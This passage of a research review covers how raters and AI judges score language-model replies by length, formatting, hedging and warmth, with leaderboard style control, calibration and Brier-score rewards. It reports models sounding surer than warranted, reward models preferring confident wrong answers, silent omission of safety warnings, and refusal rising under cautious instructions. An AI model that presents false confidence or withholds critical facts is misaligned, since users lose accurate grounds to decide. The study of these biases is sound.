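On Compar:IA, the full adjustment for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. gpt-oss-120b, which formats heavily, fell 48 places, and the more concise GPT-5.3 rose 43. The site's live ranking has its own version of style control. Switching it on in July 2026 moved GPT-5.3 from 47th to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th.

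That looks like a correction to anyone who already believed GPT-5.3 was the better model. Zilinskas and colleagues looked for evidence that doesn't depend on that belief. If style control removes only distortion, the adjusted ranking should agree more closely than the original with tests of ability that involve no voters. They compared the rankings with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many such tests. They measured agreement by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For the 38 models they could match, the correlation fell from 0.717 for the original ranking to 0.703 after adjusting for formatting and 0.635 after the full adjustment.

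Six other benchmarks gave similar results. The ranking adjusted for formatting did slightly worse than the original on all six, but the margins of error were wide enough that the true difference could be zero. The Epoch comparison also left out GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium, so it can't show whether the largest moves were improvements. The benchmarks are an imperfect standard too, since a model can answer graduate-level science questions very well and still explain things badly to a French user who wants advice.

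The result makes sense if more capable models also tend to present their answers better. Models that used more formatting also had higher unadjusted ratings (a correlation of 0.60). An adjustment that removes the whole effect of formatting will penalise some models for writing well-organised answers. Zilinskas and colleagues recommend publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings. This seems right, because the gap between them shows how far a model's position depends on presentation, and readers can decide how much of that to discount.

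### Length as bias and length as completeness

The same ambiguity surrounds length. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) found that longer responses accounted for much of the improvement from RLHF, and that rewarding length alone reproduced most of that improvement. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) adjusted for length in AlpacaEval, a test in which an AI judge compares a model's responses with those of a reference model. It used a regression that included the difference in length to estimate how often the model would have won if both responses had been equally long. This adjustment raised the test's correlation with Chatbot Arena votes from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena later adapted the same idea for style control.

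Arena's voters also favoured longer responses, but removing the effect of length still brought an AI judge closer to them, probably because the judge favoured length even more than they did. Jahan and colleagues found signs of this in newer models. When GPT-4o disagreed with people about which of two answers was better, it picked the longer one in 248 cases and the shorter one in 171.

AI judges still tend to favor longer answers in late 2026. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compares medical answers to the same question, scored by the same AI judge, and controls for which model wrote them. On one dataset, doubling an answer's length was associated with a gain of 1.31 places in the ranking, and in longer conversations the gain reached 3 places. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) reports that the winning responses in its clinical comparisons were longer, and that the preferred models tended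 to do worse on the criteria most relevant to safety.

Human raters have better reason to favor length. If they choose long responses because these are more complete, extra words should matter most when both responses are short and something is probably missing. This matches the results from Compar:IA, where greater length was associated with 44.6% higher odds of winning among the shorter half of answers, but only 6.3% higher odds among the longer half. A simple preference for length wouldn't obviously weaken like this. This pattern also helps explain why length was so prominent in PRISM, whose replies were far shorter than the typical 691 tokens on Compar:IA.

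An experiment with lawyers gives the best evidence for bias. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 write responses to 30 realistic legal tasks at three levels of quality ("excellent", "good" and "intermediate"). The instructions for each level specified how deep, precise, complete and nuanced the analysis should be, how clear its reasoning should be, and how firm its judgements should be. In 1,530 comparisons, 51 practising lawyers chose the response from the higher level 66.9% of the time. But that response was longer in 99.3% of pairs, so always choosing the longer response would have picked out the higher level more often than the lawyers did.

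Yang and colleagues then reversed the lengths. They kept each excellent response and had the model lengthen the weaker one without changing its quality, aiming to make it longer than the excellent response by as many words as it had been shorter. If the excellent response had 1,400 words and the weaker one 1,000, the new version would have about 1,800. Twelve of the lawyers returned and judged 300 of these pairs. They chose the excellent response in 43.7% of them, down from 70.3% with the original lengths.

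A simple model divides the original advantage into a part that goes with length, L, and a part that goes with everything else, Q:

before: 70.3 = 50 + Q + L

after: 43.7 = 50 + Q − L

Subtracting the second line from the first gives L = 13.3 points, and adding them gives Q = 7.0. By this calculation, length accounts for about two-thirds of the lawyers' original preference for the excellent responses, and they would choose the excellent response 57% of the time if both were the same length. Given the margin of error, length's share could plausibly be anywhere from about 43% to 94%.

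The calculation assumes that the rewriting reversed the difference in length and changed nothing else, which is doubtful. A model asked for 1,800 words instead of 1,000 may raise issues it had left out, and a lawyer could reasonably value them. Yang and colleagues therefore don't call the whole effect a bias. Another of their findings is harder to explain by content. In the original comparisons, the lawyers chose the better and longer response 64.0% of the time when the gap in length was smallest and 65.7% when it was largest, with slightly higher figures in between. If the lawyers had been judging the extra analysis, 1,000 more words should have given a response a clearer advantage than 200 more. They may have preferred the longer response regardless of the size of the gap.

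Both readings are probably partly right, to degrees that vary with the task and the rater. Length is useful evidence of completeness when responses are short and the reader can check what the extra words contain. It is weaker evidence when responses run to several pages and the reader is short of time. These lawyers had up to 20 minutes for each comparison and typically took about two minutes.

### Raters who prefer less

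Some people want shorter responses. Chen and colleagues searched the comments that PRISM participants wrote after each conversation and found that 7% had asked for a shorter response at least once, while 24% had asked for a longer or more detailed one. Similarly, 12% had praised brevity and 32% had praised detail. The search rules caught only about a fifth of such requests, so the real numbers are higher. People today might also complain about length more often than PRISM's participants did, because responses are now longer.

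Participants who had asked for shorter responses in other conversations gave length less weight when they rated new responses, even when Chen and colleagues counted only earlier conversations. If the trend extends to someone who asked for shorter responses in every conversation, the usual preference for longer replies would fall to roughly zero, but that person still wouldn't prefer short ones. A company deciding how long its answers should be may do better to ask each user than to look for a single correct length.

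Jahan and colleagues report that conciseness had a positive weight (0.17) in predicting which long-form answer people preferred. They measured conciseness by lexical density, the share of words that carry content rather than grammar, so even a 600-word answer can score as concise. The finding suggests that readers dislike padding, but they could still like long answers.

*AI Should Be More Human, Not More Complex* (Esposito, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that users "overwhelmingly prefer" concise answers with sources. In its comparison of five AI search products, 47% of participants preferred the one with the shortest answer (113 words), while 4% preferred ChatGPT, which gave the longest (466 words).

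There are good reasons to doubt this. Esposito founded the company that makes the winning product. The paper gives the number of participants as "10,000 (est.)", although a study should have an exact count. It analyses the answers to only one question in detail, a request to define a well-known website, and 113 words may well be enough for a definition. The answers also differed in sources, formatting and wording, as well as length. Among the other four products, the order of preference didn't follow length. A 237-word answer with no sources came second, ahead of a 195-word one. At most, the study suggests that people don't want a 466-word tutorial when they ask what something is.

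Better evidence would come from counterfactual pairs in which the longer version repeats itself and the shorter one leaves nothing out.

### What short answers leave out

Telling models to be brief can make them less accurate, so length is not only a bias, and training models to write less is not an obvious remedy. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 models on questions in English, French and Spanish, some based on satirical articles or misleading posts. One question asked which country planned to send elite units to protect French institutions if a particular party won the elections. No country had such a plan, so a good answer has to reject the question, whereas a model that accepts it can simply name a country.

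The researchers gave each model either neutral instructions or ones such as "Answer the question briefly". Three AI judges compared the responses with the facts and decided by majority. When told to be brief, 11 of the 17 models became significantly worse at resisting misinformation, by up to 20%. Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that brevity leaves too little room to explain why a claim is false. But some corrections are short, such as "That is satire; no country plans this", and the other six models held up reasonably well, so brevity and accuracy can be compatible. The problem also isn't limited to short answers. *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers* (Dora, 2025) describes leading models producing authoritative-sounding responses with invented details on the same benchmark.

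A more recent test measures omissions rather than errors. For *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) wrote 100 everyday scenarios with the help of AI models. In each, the assistant knows something about the user that creates a risk the user doesn't mention. For instance, the assistant knows that a user has an attached garage, and the user asks where to put a generator to keep it out of the rain. A good answer has to warn about carbon monoxide. Five models answered each question with and without a memory note that the user "prefers short, simple answers". Two AI judges then checked whether the critical points were there, and a point counted as missing only if both marked it absent.

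All five models left out critical information more often when they had the note. The share of answers with such omissions rose from 16% to 64% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and from 4% to 12% for GPT-6 Luna, which changed least. Between 78% and 96% of the answers that left out critical information gave no sign that anything was missing. A fact-check would not catch the omission if every sentence in the answer was true, as may be the case.

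These answers could have been short without the omissions. In the generator scenario, the same Gemini model gave a 23-word answer that kept the warning about distance from the house. That answer counts as brief under the definition used here, but a short answer that drops the warning does not. A rater who sees only the answer without the warning may have no way to tell that anything is missing. Seeing a longer response beside it gives the rater a chance to notice the omission, which is a reasonable basis for sometimes choosing the longer one.

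Short answers can also make decisions for the user. Twenty of Cahyono's scenarios involve choices that depend on what the user values, such as whether to take a train or a plane with two young children. Without the note, only 0% to 3% of answers picked an option without explaining the trade-off. With it, the share rose to 38% for Gemini and 33% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, but stayed at 3% for GPT-6 Luna. These answers look clear and direct, and previous studies suggest that raters like directness, but the user loses the information needed to disagree.

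Cahyono tried two remedies in a harder version of the test, where the memory also described the user as anxious and the user asked the assistant to keep things simple. The first was an instruction never to leave out anything that could change the user's decision, and to say so if details were missing. Answers then disclosed their omissions much more often. The share of Gemini's answers with unannounced omissions fell from 54% to 5%, but 58% of its answers still lacked a critical point, compared with 68% before. The second remedy had the model first list one to three things the user must know, then look at the user's preferences and write the simplified answer. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than the instruction did.

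## Caution: hedges, admitted limits and confident wording

Caution includes both the carbon monoxide warning that short answers left out and "please consult a professional" at the end of a reply about a coffee stall. A reader can act on the warning but learns almost nothing from the advice to consult someone. Researchers who count both as "uncertainty" will struggle to explain why raters mark uncertainty down.

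### Five kinds of caution

At least five different things go by the name of caution. In a reply about the coffee stall, they might look like this:

| Kind | Example | What the owner learns |
|---|---|---|
| Hedge on one claim | "You may not sell 400 cups in January, when fewer people stop." | Which figure to doubt |
| Stated probability | "I'd put the chance of selling 500 cups in the first month at 20%." | How much to doubt it |
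| Admission of not knowing | "I don't know what your council charges for a street-trading licence." | What to find out |
| General disclaimer | "AI can make mistakes. Consider consulting a professional." | Almost nothing about this plan |
| Refusal | "I can't give financial advice." | Nothing about this plan |

An easy way to test a caveat is to ask whether it would change if the facts did. A reply about a busy June wouldn't include the hedge about January, but the disclaimer would appear under a good plan, a bad plan or an unrelated answer. The disclaimer may protect the company if something goes wrong, but it can't help the owner decide. Refusing can be the right response to a harmful request, but refusing to answer the owner only protects the assistant from blame.

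The informative kinds of caution can also go wrong. A hedge can fall on the wrong claim, as in the coffee-stall reply that hedged a subtraction. A stated probability may have no basis. Microsoft's design guidance, *Linguistic uncertainty expressions*, suggests phrases such as "I am 60% confident that…", but warns that such measures can backfire and that teams should test them with their own users.

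*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) cites a study in which general disclaimers about the limits of language models reduced excessive trust. But such disclaimers make people warier of right answers as well as wrong ones. The paper itself found that how finely a response marks its uncertainty affects how much people rely on it and what they check.

Researchers don't always distinguish the five kinds. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) had a language model write answers at five levels of confidence to build a dataset of uncertain wording. The lowest level was "complete uncertainty, reject to reply", which treats refusal as an extreme hedge. But an assistant can refuse to explain something it knows well, and it can offer its best guess when it is very unsure.

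### Calibration, and what users can see of it

Calibration is the match between how confident a response sounds and how often such responses are right. Suppose an assistant answers 100 questions, and says it is 90% sure of 50 answers and 60% sure of the other 50. It is well calibrated if 45 of the "90%" answers and 30 of the "60%" answers are right. If only 35 of the "90%" answers are right, it is overconfident about those. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, which averages the gaps:

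ECE = Σ (share of answers in the group) × |average confidence − share correct|

The overconfident assistant's average gap is 0.5 × |0.90 − 0.70| + 0.5 × |0.60 − 0.60| = 0.10, or 10 percentage points.

To be useful, confidence needs a low error and must also be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. This assistant got 65 answers right, so it could cut its error to zero by saying "65% sure" every time, but its users wouldn't know which answers to check. AUC here is the chance that a right answer comes with more confidence than a wrong one (0.5 is again what guessing would score).

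*Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) argues that developers should make calibration a primary target, because miscalibration underlies failures as different as confident errors and using a thousand tokens to reason about 2 + 3. But a model can be fairly well calibrated internally and still give its users the wrong impression. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) compared a model's own confidence, taken from the probability it assigned to its answer, with participants' estimates of the chance that the answer was right. Participants saw only the question and the model's explanation.

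The participants' calibration error was much larger than the models', and on multiple-choice questions this was mostly because participants trusted the answers too much. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, with an AUC of only about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the three models' internal confidence. The models' probabilities contained useful information about which answers to doubt, but this information was not conveyed in the explanations.

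In a second experiment, 179 people read explanations that opened with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Each was long (typically 64 to 115 words, depending on the model), short (24 to 34 words) or a bare statement with no reasons. Hedges lowered people's confidence, as they should. Longer explanations raised it but didn't make people better at spotting errors (their AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with the bare statement, a difference that chance could explain). So people trust long answers partly because of their length, which is a poor guide to whether they are right.

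Steyvers and colleagues then kept only the ratings where the wording happened to match the model's confidence, such as "I am not sure" when the model's probability was low. On those ratings, people's calibration and their ability to spot errors both improved. This simulates an honest assistant, but no participant used one long enough to become familiar with it. Participants' own answers to the questions didn't improve, because most of them lacked the knowledge to replace a doubtful answer with a better one, though outside the experiment they could have looked it up.

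### Assertive wording hides errors

If confident wording makes people trust an answer, it may keep raters from noticing its flaws. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo tested this in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), using models of that time and requests for news summaries, product descriptions and how-to instructions.

The researchers first asked one group of raters to mark ten types of error in 900 responses, and another group to score the same responses for quality from 1 to 5. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of the user's request lowered it much less. But these were only the errors that raters had noticed, so the researchers needed to know what affects whether raters notice an error.

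For 1,500 new responses, they gave five models hidden instructions that changed the style. One told the model to sound "cautious, defensive and uncertain", like someone who didn't know the subject. Another asked for an authoritative, assertive and persuasive response. Two more varied complexity, with short words suited to a child or technical terms suited to an expert. Separate groups of raters scored quality, marked errors, and judged how assertive and complex the responses were. The researchers also carefully checked 300 responses themselves as an estimate of the true error rates. After they removed refusals, the share of responses with each type of error was:

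| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: raters | Factual errors: researchers | Request misstated: raters | Request misstated: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |
| Simple | 5.1% | 25.0% | 4.1% | 16.7% |
| Complex | 4.4% | 18.6% | 2.4% | 10.2% |

The cautious responses contained the fewest factual errors, half as many as the assertive ones, but raters reported the most errors in the cautious responses and the fewest in the assertive ones. In the assertive responses, they marked roughly one factual error for every eleven the researchers found, even though they had been told to check facts with Wikipedia or Google. Complexity had no comparable effect on how many factual errors raters reported.

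The researchers' rates are rough because 300 responses, if divided evenly, make only 60 per instruction, so a handful of errors either way would change the percentages noticeably. The people who checked the responses had also proposed the hypothesis. The instructions affected length as well as tone, and cautious responses tended to be shorter and therefore made fewer claims that could be wrong. Even so, the gap between what raters and researchers found was about four times as large for assertive responses as for cautious ones (22.3 points against 5.4), which is hard to explain by a few disputed cases.

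One reason may be that raters form a general impression of a response and let it influence their answer to each question about it. As an attention check, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed raters a response that belonged to a different prompt. Raters correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also reported more factual errors in it, even though being irrelevant doesn't make a statement false.

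Assertiveness and quality scores were strongly correlated (0.68), more so than complexity and quality (0.53). Causation could run either way, since good answers may sound more assertive. The average scores reported by Hosking and colleagues are more informative. Quality averaged 3.75 on a five-point scale with no special instruction, 3.84 with the assertive instruction and 2.95 with the cautious one. The assertive instruction barely raised quality, while the cautious one lowered it by 0.8 points.

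The cautious replies probably deserved part of that penalty. The cautious instruction raised the refusal rate from 3.5% to 24%, and some of the replies that weren't refusals were hardly more helpful. When a user asked how to make sloe gin, one model said it didn't know much about it and explained how to make regular gin instead. A rater who marks that reply down is objecting to the missing recipe rather than to the model's admission that it knew little.

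### A penalty for hedging, without a bonus for certainty

The same asymmetry appears in preference datasets. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, searched four of them for "weakeners" such as "I'm not sure, maybe" and "strengtheners" such as "I'm 100% certain". Strengtheners were slightly more common in the responses raters rejected (2.95%) than in those they chose (2.72%), although the researchers had expected raters to like certainty. Weakeners were also more common in rejected responses (5.02%) than in chosen ones (4.47%). In direct comparisons, raters chose responses with weakeners 9% less often than plain ones and 8% less often than ones with strengtheners.

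Plain statements did best, but they already sound confident. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of answers to obscure geography questions. Participants were willing to rely on "The answer is…" nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on an opening that claimed certainty. They chose to look up the answer about 90% of the time when the opening was a hedge. A rater who dislikes both hedges and boasts can therefore still push a model towards sounding surer than it should.

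The differences in the datasets are small, but a reward model trained on them gave average scores of 4.03 to plain openings, 0.82 to strengtheners and −1.86 to weakeners. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the gap of 5.89 between plain and hedged openings would mean that raters choose the plain one more than 99% of the time, far more often than they do in the data. The researchers tested the model on fragments such as "I think it's", with no answer after them, so the size of the gap may mean little, though the order is still informative.

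It may also explain why, in the same study, versions of GPT-3 and LLaMA-2 trained with RLHF used more strengtheners than weakeners, while their base versions did the opposite, even though raters hadn't rewarded strengtheners. Most of the test prompts asked the models to express their certainty, which left less room for plain statements, so a model trained to avoid weakeners would tend to use strengtheners. Raters may not be the only source of the problem. *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty* (2025) found that the number 100 is very common in newspaper articles, often in quotations from people who say they are absolutely certain, so models may be exposed to lopsided expressions of confidence before any rater sees their output.

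A cleaner test keeps the answer fixed and changes only the hedge. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, did this with five reward models, including the leader on a standard benchmark. They compared "The answer is…" with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is…", and set out how a sound reward model should rank the four possibilities:

correct and direct ≥ correct but hedged ≥ wrong but hedged ≥ wrong and direct

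All five models scored direct wrong answers above hedged wrong ones, the reverse of the expected order. Adding the hedge to correct answers lowered the models' accuracy at picking them over wrong ones by an average of 22.6%.

Fein and colleagues partly repaired this without retraining. They averaged a reward model's internal activity over hedged answers, subtracted the average for direct answers, and removed the resulting direction from the model's calculations. The repaired models gave direct answers higher scores on questions where they could already tell right from wrong, and hedged answers higher scores where they couldn't. So the reward models contained some information about when caution was appropriate, but a general penalty for hedging had obscured it.

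AI judges show a similar pattern. *Style over Substance?* (2026) had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash review versions of 504 scientific papers that differed in how much they hedged. More hedging consistently lowered the scores, but adding confident phrases didn't reliably raise them. In *I Think, Therefore I Am Under-Qualified?* (2025), AI graders gave hedged job interview answers an average score of 2.610 and confident ones 3.276. These results aren't direct evidence about people, but they suggest that replacing human raters with current models wouldn't remove the penalty for hedging.

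### What users do with a hedge

Whether the penalty does harm depends on whether hedges help readers. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight hard yes-or-no medical questions. Most saw answers from a fictional AI search engine that was right on four questions and wrong on four. For some participants, half of the answers opened with a first-person hedge ("I'm not sure, but it seems…"), and for others, half opened with an impersonal one ("It's not clear, but it seems…"). Everyone could use the internet.

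| | AI, no hedges | AI, first-person hedges | AI, impersonal hedges | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same answer as the AI | 80.9% | 74.8% | 77.6% | 58.4% |
| Correct answers | 63.9% | 72.8% | 67.9% | 74.2% |
| Willingness to use the AI (1–5) | 3.25 | 2.91 | 3.36 | – |

In Kim and colleagues' study, first-person hedges made people more accurate but less willing to use the system. Impersonal hedges had no statistically clear effect on either measure. One participant complained that the system was "very non-committal in its answers" and so hard to trust. If raters choose the assistant they would rather use, they may reject the wording that helps them most. But the study didn't ask people to choose between two responses, so this is a guess about raters based on how users behaved.

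Surprisingly, these hedges helped even though the researchers had placed them at random, so that they were as likely to fall on right answers as on wrong ones. They probably helped because the system was wrong half the time, which made any added doubt useful. A first-person hedge lowered people's accuracy from 92.2% to 89.2% on questions the system got right, but raised it from 43.6% to 52.0% on questions the system got wrong. If those effects held for other systems, random hedging would stop improving people's accuracy once the system was right about 74% of the time, because the losses and gains would roughly cancel (0.74 × 3.0 ≈ 0.26 × 8.4). The estimates are too noisy to take that threshold literally, but a strong modern assistant that hedged at random could easily do more harm than good.

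The main issue then is where the hedges fall. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested hedges that fell only on an AI partner's wrong turns. People's acceptance of those errors dropped from 59% to 34%, and their acceptance of correct turns hardly changed. When an automatic measure of uncertainty was used to place the hedges, 69% of them fell on real errors. Acceptance of those errors fell less, from 57% to 41%, while acceptance of the correct turns that were wrongly flagged fell from 87% to 49%. The differences with automatic hedging weren't statistically significant overall, but they suggest that misplaced hedges can make people much less likely to accept correct turns.

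People can quickly learn to use reliable hedges. Zhou and colleagues had participants play 50 rounds of a trivia game with an AI called Marvin. Relying on a right answer earned a point, relying on a wrong one lost a point, and choosing to look up the answer scored nothing. When Marvin sounded certain only if it was right and hedged only if it was wrong, participants made the right decision 97% of the time.

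In another version, Marvin gave five confident wrong answers during the first 20 rounds. Participants' accuracy was 76% in those rounds and only 86% afterwards, even though Marvin was perfectly calibrated by then. When Marvin instead hedged five right answers, accuracy was 66% in the early rounds but recovered to 98%. This is modest evidence, since each version had only 25 people and they guessed only capital cities. It suggests that false confidence harms accuracy for longer than needless hedging does, an effect that a rater can't see when judging a single response. The title of *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025) indicates that the problem isn't confined to English.

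### What a caveat costs

Hedging makes answers longer. Putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of "No. £1,200 in sales won't cover £1,500 in rent" nearly doubles its length. If every claim in a long answer is hedged, the reader also has to work out which hedges matter.

Hedging can do more harm to clarity. Someone who asks whether to sign a lease needs a recommendation, and "it may be worth considering whether to sign" doesn't give one. Writers can avoid much of this harm by hedging only the part they doubt, as in "No. Even if you sell all 400 cups, £1,200 won't cover £1,500 in rent." The five extra words show that the sales forecast is uncertain and leave the arithmetic and the advice plain. A longer explanation of the doubt isn't always better, because length by itself makes people more confident in an answer, as Steyvers and colleagues found.

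Readers may also take a caveat as evasion. Kim and colleagues asked the 186 people who had seen hedges why the system used them. Most (102) thought it could not answer the question, for example because its sources conflicted. A few suspected the hedges were there for other reasons, such as to avoid liability or make the system seem thoughtful. Such a reader has little reason to check the answer and may just like the system less.

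How much caution is worthwhile depends on the stakes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, notes that people may prefer a cautious answer when safety is critical and dislike the same caution in casual conversation. A reward model trained on a mix of preferences from both settings will learn an average that suits neither.

### When raters are right to mark caution down

Much of the penalty for hedging may reflect good judgement. A disclaimer that appears under every answer takes time to read and adds no information, so a rater should prefer the same answer without it. Raters can also be right to reject answers with informative hedges. In Zhou and colleagues' tests of nine models, answers with confident wording (strengtheners) were right 53% of the time, and answers with hedges (weakeners) 32%. If two responses give different answers and only one hedges, the confident one is more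 likely to be right, so a rater who cares only about accuracy will reject many hedged answers.

This defence doesn't cover cases where two responses make the same doubtful claim and only one admits the doubt. Researchers could test these cases by writing a right and a wrong answer to each question, each with and without a hedge, and having raters choose between the two versions of an answer before and after they learn the truth. Raters who know an answer is wrong should favour the hedged version, and any who still prefer the direct one would be showing a preference for false confidence.

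Raters' choices before they learn the truth are harder to interpret, because they depend on what raters expect a hedge to mean. An experiment could show one group an assistant that hedges mainly when it is wrong, and another group an assistant that hedges at random. If raters object only to uninformative hedges, they should mark hedges down in the second group but accept them in the first. If they mark hedges down equally in both groups, they object to informative hedges too.

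The closest existing evidence comes from *MetaFaith* (2025), which used prompts to make a model's hedges match its actual confidence. Human annotators preferred the resulting answers to those produced by a simple request to express uncertainty, with a win rate of 83% counting only absolute wins. People can evidently value well-placed caution over badly placed caution. But the comparison didn't include answers without hedges, which are the usual alternative to hedged answers in preference data.

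However, Hosking and colleagues told their raters to look for errors, and the raters reported the fewest in the answers that had nearly the most, which a dislike of empty caution can't explain. Raters probably reject useless hedges for good reasons and also let confident wording persuade them that an answer is right. Preference data alone can't separate these two effects, so a developer who wants to keep useful caution needs another source of information about which answers are correct.

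### Rewards that repay calibrated confidence

Where a program can check the answer, developers can reward calibration directly and leave raters out of it. Reasoning models usually learn from a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Under that rule a wild guess costs nothing, and the model gains nothing by admitting that it is guessing. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) has the model state its confidence as well, and subtracts a penalty called the Brier score:

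reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if wrong, and q is the stated confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose the answer has a 60% chance of being right. A model that claims to be certain gets a reward of 1 when right and −1 when wrong, for an average of 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.20. If it says "60%", it gets 0.84 when right and −0.36 when wrong, for an average of 0.36, which is the highest average any stated confidence can get.

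That holds in general. If the true chance of being right is p, the average reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

and its slope with respect to q is 2(p − q), which is zero only when q equals p. At that point the average reward is p², which grows with p, so the model also gains by choosing the answer most likely to be right. It can't do better by deliberately giving a wrong answer and saying "0%", because that earns exactly zero. In the experiments, ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse, while the new reward improved it.

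Later work varies the method. *RL-ARC* (2026) uses the same difference between correctness and Brier score, but also uses the confidence a model expresses while reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based only on the Brier score with one based on entropy, which measures how widely a model spreads its probability over possible answers.

These methods work only for questions whose answers can be checked, such as maths problems. Whether the owner of a coffee stall should sign a lease can't be checked that way, and for such questions companies still depend heavily on what raters prefer. The methods also train the model to give its confidence as a number, but most users read sentences. A model could learn to report 60% confidence accurately when asked for a figure and still write "The answer is…" in conversation, especially if later training on preference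 pairs penalises the hedge.

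## Warmth: friendly tone, empathy and accuracy

Hedging changes how sure a reply sounds. Warmth changes how friendly it sounds, and in principle it can do this without touching the content. Each reply below gives the owner of the coffee stall the same correction:

| Addition | Reply |
|---|---|
| None | "£1,200 in sales won't cover £1,500 in rent." |
| Warmth | "I'm glad you asked before signing. £1,200 in sales won't cover £1,500 in rent." |
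| Empathy | "You've been looking forward to this, so it may be hard to hear. £1,200 in sales won't cover £1,500 in rent." |
| Human-likeness | "Hmm, I went over this twice with my morning coffee. £1,200 in sales won't cover £1,500 in rent." |
| Enthusiasm | "Ooh, let's run the numbers! £1,200 in sales won't cover £1,500 in rent!" |
| Praise | "Your plan is very well thought out. £1,200 in sales won't cover £1,500 in rent." |

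A reply shows empathy when it responds to the user's feelings or situation, even in a plain tone. Human-likeness is how much a text reads as if a person had written it. An assistant that mentions its morning coffee sounds human but makes a false claim. Enthusiasm, or an energetic tone, suits a holiday plan better than a diagnosis. Praise is a judgement about the user's work, so it can be wrong, as when a reply calls a business plan well thought out although the business couldn't pay its rent. Studies of warmth often mix these qualities, which partly explains why their findings differ.

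### Whether raters choose the friendlier reply

In 2025 Chatbot Arena extended style control to tone. Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the assistant's side of each conversation into one of five categories, from "very negative" to "very positive". Arena then added these categories and emoji count to its ranking formula, alongside length and formatting. A positive tone had a strong positive weight, even when the formula left out formatting, while neutral and negative tones counted against a response. With the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, and the more subdued Claude 3.7 rose.

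Before any adjustment, very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative responses also beat neutral ones, though only 54% of the time. Arena suspects that some users had asked the model to insult them and then voted for the tone they had requested.

These results are weaker evidence about warmth than they look. Arena defined "very positive" as "extremely enthusiastic, excited, highly encouraging, very cheerful", which is closer to enthusiasm than to warmth. Arena also warns that the cheerful responses may simply have been better.

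Cheng, Yu and Jurafsky (2025), in *HUMT DUMT*, found what looks like the opposite. They measured human-likeness by asking GPT-2, a small early language model, how probable a text would be as the words of a person or of a thing:

HumT = log [ P(text after "He said" or "She said") / P(text after "It said") ]

In all five preference datasets tested, the responses that raters chose were 1% to 4% less human-like than the ones they rejected. The gap was largest in PRISM. For greetings, the chosen responses were instead 3% more human-like, but chance could explain that difference.

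Raters who dislike human-likeness may not dislike warmth. The correlation between human-likeness and warmth was 0.45, so each accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the other. On a similar measure of warmth, the chosen responses in PRISM scored only 1% lower than the rejected ones. Differences in response quality may also explain part of the result. In one Arena pair, the losing response to a programming question began by saying it could help, while the winning one began by explaining what to do.

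Cheng and colleagues used DPO to make a Llama 3 model less human-like and showed people its responses next to the original model's. The majority preferred the less human-like response on 40% of 500 prompts and the original on 36%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some people found the original "friendly" and "engaging", while others wanted fewer pleasantries or objected to an AI apologising when it has no feelings.

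Chevi, Inui and colleagues (2025), in *How Individual Traits and Language Styles Shape Preferences In Open-ended User-LLM Interaction*, tried to hold content roughly constant by comparing only responses with similar meanings. Greater friendliness was associated with 28.9% higher odds of winning in one of three datasets, which would raise a 50% chance of winning to 56%, but had no detectable effect in the other two. The task probably matters, since Li and colleagues had found that Arena voters liked friendliness in conversation but disliked it in translations and summaries. Personality may matter too. In a second study by Chevi and colleagues, with only ten participants, more extraverted people preferred less friendly responses.

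People largely agree on which of two replies sounds more empathetic. Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, had people rate AI-written answers from 1 to 5. Some raters gave much higher scores than others, but they tended to rank the answers to a given question in the same order. The warmth measure from Cheng and colleagues compares how probable a text would be if a friend said it and if a stranger did. It agreed with the human rankings in only 31% of pairs, whereas Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed in 80%. Evidently, a text can sound like a friend without seeming empathetic.

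### Friendliness over a month

A vote on a single response may overstate how much people like a friendly assistant. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) built five versions of Llama 3.1 70B that sounded anywhere from formal and distant to eager for a relationship. They added or subtracted a steering vector, a pattern of internal activity, while the model wrote. About 2,000 British adults each talked to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks, and scored it from 0 to 100 after each conversation.

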